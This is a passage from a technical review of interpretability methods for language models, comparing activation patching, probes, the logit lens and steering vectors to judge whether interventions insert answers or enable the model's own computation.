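Subtracting one total from the other gives the same result for the first two donors, although the second adds twice as much. The conditional quantity corrects this, but it is as high for the second donor as for the one that holds the city. A patch overwrites the recipient's state, so patching in the second donor would remove the continent from that position and leave two candidates. Judging a patch therefore requires both the donor's total and the amount the donor adds.

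Hewitt and colleagues applied the correction to parts of speech in the model RoBERTa. Ordinary probing had suggested that this information fades in the later layers, but the conditional measure showed that only the part already available from the input layer fades.

### Comparing recovery and answer content by layer

The researcher can now plot, for the same token position, how often the patch corrects the error at each layer and how much of the answer the donor's state holds there. If patching works from layer 8 but the answer becomes readable only at layer 18, that favours repair, because the state at layer 8 apparently has no answer to insert. If patching starts to work only at layer 18, insertion remains possible. Jang and colleagues had stronger evidence than trying to read the answer from the state could give, because their donor states came from runs about other countries.

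Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts the curves on a common scale. To be right a share a of the time among K equally likely answers, a predictor needs at least

log₂ K − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂(K − 1) bits

where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). With eight possible answers, being right 60% of the time takes at least 0.9 bits. If a probe can extract only 0.1 bits from the layer-8 state, that would support an accuracy of about 26% at most. A patch that corrects 60% of errors there must draw on something else. That could be the recipient's prompt and the model's stored knowledge, or information in the state that the probe can't use.

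### A result, or the means to compute it

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas tested what the model could do after a patch instead of trying to read the state. On 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, they copied states from the model's written reasoning into a run whose prompt asked for only the final number. They tried every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers and let the patched model write up to 400 tokens.

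| Correct answers (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no patch | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Direct answer, no patch | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| At least one patch works | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Average patch, early layers | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Average patch, middle layers | 31.4 | 27.9 |
| Average patch, late layers | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| Average patch, first quarter of the reasoning | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Average patch, last quarter of the reasoning | 22.0 | 23.2 |
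| Average patch from a verb | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| Average patch from a number used in a calculation | 13.2 | 11.5 |

The rates above 99% mean little because, as with the any-pair rule in back-patching, a problem counts as solved if any one of many patches works. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches worked, or about 650 per problem, and more than that were tried. The averages are more informative, and some of the gains are small. In Qwen's early layers, the average patch was five points better than no patch.

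States from early in the reasoning and from verbs worked better than states from late in the reasoning and from numbers, which suggests that most patches didn't deliver finished results. Llama's accuracy also depended on how much of the solution it wrote after the patch. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full solution and 51.8% when it wrote only equations. When it gave just a final number, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more than with no patch. Number-only replies did somewhat better with states from the last quarter of the reasoning (15.3%), so a few late patches may have delivered a result.

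Limiting the length of the reply gave a clearer test, because a model with fewer than 25 tokens has little room to calculate, so a successful patch must supply the answer or something close to it. Under this limit, states from the last quarter solved the most problems, but only after a search that combined at least 50 locations. With longer replies, a single location in the first quarter solved 71% or 80% of problems, depending on the limit, while no single location in the other quarters solved more than 24%.

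A state from the opening of a solution can hardly hold the results of calculations that the model hasn't written yet. The 80% is also close to the 84.6% that Llama scores when it reasons in writing. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that these states encode information for solving the task. More simply, the most effective states may mainly carry the instruction to reason step by step, which the donor's prompt contained and the recipient's prompt ruled out. The model would then solve the problem from the text in its own prompt. This experiment can't separate the two explanations because the donor and recipient always shared a problem. Patching in an opening state from a different problem could separate them.

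To test for generic disruption, Mehrafarin and colleagues rotated the state in each of the 65,000 successful patches towards a random direction without changing its length. The cosine similarity between the rotated and original states, α, measures how much of the original direction remained.

| α | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still correct (%) | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 |

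The steady decline is good evidence that the state's direction matters. The paper also attributes roughly a fifth of the effect to generic disturbance, but that conclusion is less secure. It tested noise only where the real patch had worked, so the real patch scored 100% by construction. Across all locations, real patches in Llama worked about 20–31% of the time, and the paper gives no noise rate for that full set. The sample also gives the most weight to problems with many successful patches, which are probably the easier ones.

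### A chosen option without its letter

A reading can fail because it tests for the wrong form of the answer. In a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an option and then output its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied how Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B do this on 2,365 four-option school science questions. They trained probes to identify the winning option at the line break after the last option and at each token of the closing "Answer: (".

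In the middle layers, the probes at the line break could identify the winning option. To find out what information the probes were using, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. The probe at the line break could still identify the winning option's position, but it failed to predict the new letter. Close to the point where the model answers, the probe could predict the new letter but not the position.

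A researcher using the logit lens to look for "B" at the line break could therefore find nothing, even though the state already encoded the choice of the second option. If patching that state then produced "B", the result would look like repair, although the patch had supplied the choice and the model only had to convert it to a label. Probes for factual recall also need to cover every form that determines the answer, such as its English translation or a bridge entity.

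### Readable but unused

Wong and colleagues also patched the directions that their probes had found. Patching at the line break after the last option had almost no effect on the answer. The effect rose sharply only at the final "(". The choice was therefore readable at the line break, but that copy of it did not control the output. Patching did affect the answer at earlier positions, after the individual options. There, they patched a single direction for whether an option is correct, matching options by letter, and got recovery scores of 0.75–0.87 in Llama and 0.38–0.45 in Qwen.

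*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that a signal in Qwen2.5-7B for how much authority the prompt has could be read almost perfectly. The signal scored between 0.995 and 1.000, where 1 means perfect separation, when transferred between facts about states and facts about countries. Yet swapping it at one layer changed the model's behaviour by only 0.001 in one direction and −0.008 in the other.

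The correct answer can be readable in a run even when the model answers wrongly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a task with about 50 possible values in which the model was right 25.5% of the time. When it chose a wrong value, a probe on the last layer still found the correct one 73.9% of the time. By Fano's inequality, these accuracies correspond to about 0.6 and 3.3 bits of information about the correct value, though the second figure is only a rough guide because it covers only the runs with wrong answers.

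Ruscio and Thompson found the same gap in factual recall. In a substantial share of errors, the logit lens, a tuned reader and a trained probe all detected the answer, but the model chose another token. They then strengthened the answer directly in the final state h:

h_new = h + (T − π) u

Here u is the answer's direction in the output matrix, scaled to length 1; π is the state's current strength along u; and T is the median strength in the model's successful runs. In most of the models, the edit ranked the correct first token highest for most errors. No layers remain to process the edit, so the whole gain is a direct effect. Ruscio and Thompson could calculate in advance when the original wrong answer would still rank above the correct one. Most of the full answers remained wrong, and Ruscio and Thompson say that such edits don't identify what caused the error.

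### Unreadable but present

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) made the layer-by-layer comparison in a 12-layer image model trained to count up to ten black shapes. They copied the state at one shape in a two-shape image to the same shape in an image where it appeared alone. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although the count could be decoded from such states only weakly with a probe. In the last layers, the probe was right more than 90% of the time, but the patch had no effect.

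The recipient image contained only one shape, so the extra one in the middle-layer result must have come from the donor's state, even though the rule for comparing the two curves would count that result as evidence of repair. The donor's state may have held a faint version of the count, or something simpler such as "there is another shape elsewhere". With three or four shapes, patching often raised the count without restoring the full number, which fits either explanation. A weak reading therefore did not prove that the patch had supplied nothing.

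A reader can completely miss information that a state holds. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught invented facts to the inspected model but not to the reading model, Patchscopes and the trained reader both scored zero on all six attributes. In a related test with fewer possible values, a simple probe on the inspected model's states scored 18–38%, while guessing would score at least 10%. Steering vectors can also change a model's answers even when no reader finds the answer in the vectors.

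Failing to read the answer from a state is therefore stronger evidence that the answer is absent if the same method succeeds on states that certainly hold it. The final state of a correct run is one such state. Patchscopes missed the answer in some of the correct runs that Biran and colleagues examined.

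## Whether a steering vector carries an answer, a label or an instruction

A steering vector is a difference between average activations, so the model never produced it as a hidden state. Methods for reading ordinary hidden states may therefore miss information in it. But the researcher knows which prompts were used to build the vector, and can change the answers in those prompts or remove part of the vector, then test what still works.

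### How an answer gets into a vector

Suppose, as a simplification, that each state is the sum of a part for its answer and a part for everything else. A vector made by subtracting the average of prompt set B from the average of set A then holds each answer x in the amount

(share of prompts in A with answer x) − (share of prompts in B with answer x)

When each set contains one prompt, the vector holds all of A's answer. If h′ is a state from a correct run and h is the matching state from the failed run, adding the vector at strength 1 gives h + (h′ − h) = h′, the same result as patching in h′. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* about one of their own experiments, in which they built vectors from single examples and tested them on the same examples.

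Using more prompts dilutes an answer only if the answers vary. If Islam is the main religion of seven of the ten countries in set A and two of the ten in set B, the vector contains "Islam" at half strength (0.7 − 0.2), and adding more countries in the same proportions doesn't weaken it. Averaging over ten relations keeps each answer's share small in Lu and colleagues' multilingual vectors.

A steering vector made from multiple-choice prompts can encode the answer letter. *CBMAS* (2026) makes a vector for supportive replies from pairs of prompts that end in "I choose (A)" and "I choose (B)", where A is always the supportive reply. By the formula, the vector includes the full difference between the letters A and B, along with anything that marks support. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the general method, in which either the matching or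 the non-matching answer is appended to the same prompt. If the matching answer is A in half of the prompts, the letters should cancel out.

An early study, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), reports that steering worked better when the wanted option had a particular letter or position, which varied by dataset. But *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which introduced the multiple-choice recipe, found that a refusal vector pointed the same way as the model's states at phrases such as "I cannot help" in ordinary text. Those phrases contain no option letters, so the vector must hold information about refusal, not only about option letters.

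### Relabelling the options after building the vector

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the letter from the meaning by changing the labels after building the vector. They used descriptions of behaviour that is taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The procedure for a vector meant to push from "taboo" to "expected" is as follows.

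1. Show the model a situation and the options A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected). Record the state at the last token before the answer.
2. Average the states for situations where "expected" is right, and subtract the average for matched situations where "taboo" is right.
3. Fix the vector, the layer and the strength.
4. Relabel the options for new situations, for example as A (expected), B (taboo) and C (normal).
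5. Add the vector and measure how the log-likelihood of each letter changes. If the vector carries the meaning, A should gain on B. If it carries the old letters, C should gain on A.
6. Subtract the change that random vectors of the same length produce.

The prompts in step 1 end before any answer, but the letter can still enter the vector because the model is already preparing to output it.

The table gives the average gains over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three pairs of labels.

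| Meaning of A, B, C | Gain for the old letter | Gain for the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original labels, nobody could tell the two explanations apart. After relabelling, the old letter always gained more than the meaning did.

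The rows overlap somewhat, since a relabelling may leave one label where it was. Averaging over all six rows removes the overlap because each label has each letter equally often. A vector that followed only letters would then average zero in the last column, and one that followed only meaning would average zero in the middle column. The averages are 3.6 for letters and 1.0 for meaning, which add up to the original 4.6. By this rough calculation, nearly four-fifths of the steering effect came from the letters.

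A further test also varied the display order and the symbols. In every model, the effect followed the letter more than the row, and it shrank when other symbols replaced A, B and C. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 4.68 to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and to 0.32 with 1, 2 and 3. Most of the vector's effect was therefore tied to the three original letters.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible. For many training prompts, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the state most increases one letter's logit relative to another's. They took the few directions (at most 16) that summarise these, and split the vector v into a part within them and a remainder at right angles:

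v = v_letters + v_rest, with ‖v‖² = ‖v_letters‖² + ‖v_rest‖²

The letter part of the steering vector had 15.4% of the squared norm, or about 39% of the length, and kept 96.3% of the old-letter effect. The remainder had 84.6% of the squared norm and kept 1.0% of the effect. The letter part's large effect is partly a result of the method, since the researchers chose its directions for their influence on the letters. The remainder's small effect is more informative, because it shows that most of a vector can contribute almost nothing to its measured success. Removing the letter part didn't make steering follow the meaning any better.

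With vectors of equal length, the meaning gained more than the old letter halfway through the models' layers, but the old letter gained more at three-quarters depth, the setting used in the main test. The old-letter effect fell by 98.3% when Gao and colleagues took the vector from the end of the situation, before the model had seen the options.

The result has exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter in the test with varied symbols and order, and on a task about logical relations between sentences. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average followed the meaning under all five relabellings. That test used layers about halfway up in three of the four models, so depth may explain part of the difference.

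None of these tasks involves recalling facts, but the lesson also applies to multiple-choice questions about facts. A vector that raises accuracy when the options keep the same letters may only be favouring one letter. Testing the vector on free-text answers is another check. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for Llama 2 and found that the refusal vector, which had a large effect in the A/B format, did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector failed in the A/B format but made free-text replies more sycophantic.

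### Splitting a vector along the output direction

When the answer is a word, a steering vector may likewise just raise that word's logit. Wu and colleagues (not the group that replied to Makelov) tested this with tool calling. A tool is an outside function, such as a weather service, that a model uses by writing its name. For each tool, the researchers averaged the final-token states of two or three requests that need it. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gives a vector that should switch the model from the first tool to the second. Added at the last layer, these vectors made the model write the chosen tool's full name for 56–78% of 210 pairs, depending on the model.

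Let u be the direction that sets the logit of the target name's first token, scaled to length 1. Any vector d splits into

d = (u · d) u + d_rest

The first part raises the target's logit and the remainder doesn't affect it directly. In this study the first part had only 7–17% of the vector's length, so Wu and colleagues tested both parts at their natural size and again after stretching each to the length of the whole vector. These are the percentages of 30 pairs that switched at the last layer:

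| Model | Whole vector | Output part, natural | Output part, stretched | Remainder, natural | Remainder, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97 | 0 | 100 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 93 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 7 | 93 | 17 | 17 |

The output part is sufficient when stretched far enough, but it almost never works alone at its natural size. A researcher who tested only natural sizes could therefore wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant. Stretching can't make the remainder work, since it already has at least 98% of the length.

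Neither part works alone at its natural size, but their sum does, probably because the remainder still lowers the logit of the original tool's name. Suppose the original name has a logit of 12 and the target 8, and the vector raises the target by 2 and lowers the original by 3. The target then wins by 10 to 9, but it would lose by 10 to 12 if only the target were raised and by 8 to 9 if only the original were lowered. Removing the output directions of every listed tool eliminated the switches that the remainder had still produced at the last layer, which is consistent with this explanation.

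The result reverses in the middle layers. The next table shows the number of switches out of 210 pairs, on requests that Wu and colleagues had not used to build the vectors. The middle column shows results after removing the output directions of all 15 tools from the vector and rescaling the rest to full length. The last column comes from a companion run that used only the target tool's output direction, scaled to the same length.

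| Model and layer | Whole vector | Output directions removed | Output direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 91 | 91 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 120 | 1 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 122 | 112 | 45 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 148 | 2 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 54 | 52 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 126 | 0 | 159 |

At the last layer, the steering vector has no effect beyond that of boosting the target's name. In the middle layers, it hardly depends on the name's output direction. Wu and colleagues picked these layers because the gap between the vector and the output direction was largest there, but the vector still outperformed the output direction at the same layers when they held out different requests.

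The middle-layer vector could still hold the tool's name in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode. In a relabelling test, Wu and colleagues gave the tools new names with similar meanings, such as "mail" for "send_email", and reused the old vectors. In the middle layers, these produced the new name for 44, 13 and 27 of the 210 pairs in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, compared with 2, 1 and 4 for random vectors. So something in the vectors identifies the tool independently of its name. But vectors rebuilt with the new names produced them for 126, 132 and 60 pairs, so the old vectors lost much of their effect when the names changed.

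### Applying the split to a factual repair

The same test works for a repair that changes the model's answer for Thailand from "Islam" to "Buddhism", whether the researcher used a vector or a patch. For a patch, d is the donor's state minus the recipient's. The researcher removes the output directions of both answers from d, rescales the remainder to d's original length and repeats the intervention. The controls are a random vector of the same length and the output directions by themselves.

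If the repair disappears when the answer's output directions are removed from the vector, and steering with those directions alone works, the vector was inserting the answer. If the repair survives, it did not depend on writing the answer word directly. The removed directions should also include those for the answer in other languages and for any bridge entity that leads to it. Even this longer list covers only forms that can be decoded with the output matrix, so a repair that survives in the middle layers is weaker evidence than one that disappears.

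Answers that begin with the same token provide another check on what a vector carries. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", and no last-layer vector could switch a request from one of them to another. The edit affected only their shared first token, and the model then finished the name it was already going to write. Similarly, a last-layer vector that only makes "New" more likely can't determine whether the model writes New York or New Delhi. If a repair at that layer corrects an answer of several words, the model must have supplied the later words itself.

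### One vector and many capitals

Some vectors are built to carry a task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. For instance, if the prompt lists several words with their opposites, the task is to give the opposite of the next word.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes how to build a function vector. The researcher first averages each attention head's output over prompts with correct examples. The researcher then runs the model on prompts whose examples have been shuffled so that they no longer demonstrate the task, replaces one head's output at a time with its average, and records how much the probability of the right answer rises. The function vector is the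 sum of the averages for the heads with the largest effects. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples makes the model perform the task on a new word. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success yet in getting Gemma 3 models to perform tasks this way.

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often hold information about the set of possible outputs, such as city names. That information alone wasn't enough to rebuild a working vector, so the vectors also hold something else.

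Nadaf (2026) applied a simpler version to 12 tasks in six models in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. The vector was the average state on prompts with five worked examples minus the average on the same questions without examples. Adding one vector at layer 4 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced the right capital of a country in 88.0% of cases with the best of eight question wordings, and in 66.5% on average across all eight. The model scored 8% without the vector and 84% with five examples in the prompt.

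The vector was the same for every country, so it can't have specified the individual capitals. The same is true of the single vector that Jang and colleagues used for their invented countries. If the vector encoded one capital, it could produce the correct answer to only one of the 50 test questions, or 2%. Encoding a little of every capital wouldn't help either, because a vector that adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and 2 to that of "Tokyo" adds the same amounts whether the question is about France or Japan.

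The argument is much weaker for tasks with few answers. In one of Nadaf's tasks, the answer is the colour of an object. A classifier that had learned only which colours are common could place the right one in its top ten about 88% of the time, so a vector that favours "red" and "green" might do fairly well on this task without any recall.

When Nadaf applied the logit lens to the vectors, the top tokens were mostly meaningless fragments, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. He concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. For capitals, the fact that the vector is constant is better evidence for this than the logit lens result, because a vector at layer 4 could contain a lot of information that the output matrix can't decode.

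The paper's most striking comparison is between the 0.880 and 0.056, the share of cases in which the logit lens found the capital among the top ten tokens at the best layer. But the 0.056 comes from runs without the vector, so it shows that the model had not reached the capital by itself. That is less surprising than if the answer had stayed hidden in a run that ended correctly.

Nadaf also applied the lens to the steered runs and found the capital in at most 0.078 of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the success rate, because at the top layer the lens should match the model's next token. The difference may come from the scoring, which counted a steered reply as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in its first five tokens, while the lens checked only for the capital's first token at the first position. A reply with a space or an article before the capital would count as correct but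 fail the lens check. A trained probe with a hidden layer did better on the unsteered states, scoring 0.396. Steering often made the answers readable in Mistral, unlike in Llama and Gemma. For colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the share of readable answers rose from 0.012 to 0.918.

Success with such a vector is good evidence that the model stores the capitals but had not retrieved them. It is weaker evidence about why it had not, because the best wording was "country_capital: X →", which a base model may not process as a question.

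### Strengthening the answer that was already ahead

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that a vector meant to favour correct answers may instead favour whichever answer the model was already more likely to give. They group all replies that give the same answer into an "answer basin" and measure each basin's total probability.

Researchers built a vector in Gemma 3 4B by subtracting the model's average state after wrong answers from its average state after correct ones. They then tested it on multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. Whichever answer had been more likely before steering gained more from the vector, whether it was correct or wrong.

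This may be because, for a competent model, the correct answer to most questions is also the more likely one, so an average of correct minus wrong is also an average of likely minus unlikely. Yu and colleagues separated correctness from likelihood by choosing questions on which the model gave the wrong answer a higher likelihood. In a two-dimensional projection, vectors from those questions pointed nearly opposite to vectors from the others, although both were computed as correct minus wrong. In a related test on school science questions, they trained a probe only to rank wrong answers by their likelihood under Qwen2.5-7B. The probe then picked the right answer to new questions 78.0% of the time.

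Amplification is limited as a repair because it never changes which of two answers the model ranks higher. A model that always gives its top answer would make the same errors as before. Suppose the vector doubles the log-odds between two answers. If the right answer starts at 60%, it rises to about 69%, and if it starts at 40%, it falls to about 31%. The average score can still improve when the right answer usually leads, and a model that samples its replies will be right more often on the questions where it leads.

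Pure amplification therefore can't explain a repair in which the top answer changes from wrong to right, as it did for most of the capitals in Nadaf's study. It is a serious alternative explanation when a study reports only changes in probability, or averages over questions the model mostly gets right. Reporting results separately for questions the model initially got wrong would settle whether amplification could explain them. The steering evidence comes from one small model and two benchmarks, neither of which tests factual recall.

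### An error that a probe can detect but a vector can't correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, reports that steering failed to correct a kind of error that a probe could partly detect. Llama 3.1 8B made these errors on medical exam questions that it answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got wrong in others after long reasoning. The probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind.

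On 1,273 questions, Liu tried to correct the errors with 29 versions of steering that differed in direction, layer and strength. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors aimed at a particular type of error had an average effect near zero, and a vector for what all the error types shared lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. A refusal vector added in the same way had its expected effect, which shows that the steering method worked.

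The error direction overlapped heavily with the general difference between correct and incorrect runs. Removing it from the state lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions did not lower it on average. Liu suggests that the model also uses these directions for reasoning. A small network trained to adjust each state individually gained 2.8 points, slightly more than any fixed vector.

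These errors arise during a long chain of reasoning, and the probe performed close to chance on the state at the end of the question. A fixed vector may do better on a recall failure that happens in one step. But counts of individual answers matter for any repair. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined in full, and removing the error direction corrected 131 wrong answers while spoiling 177 right ones. If Liu had tested it only on questions the model got wrong, the results would have shown the 131 corrections and missed the 177 new errors.
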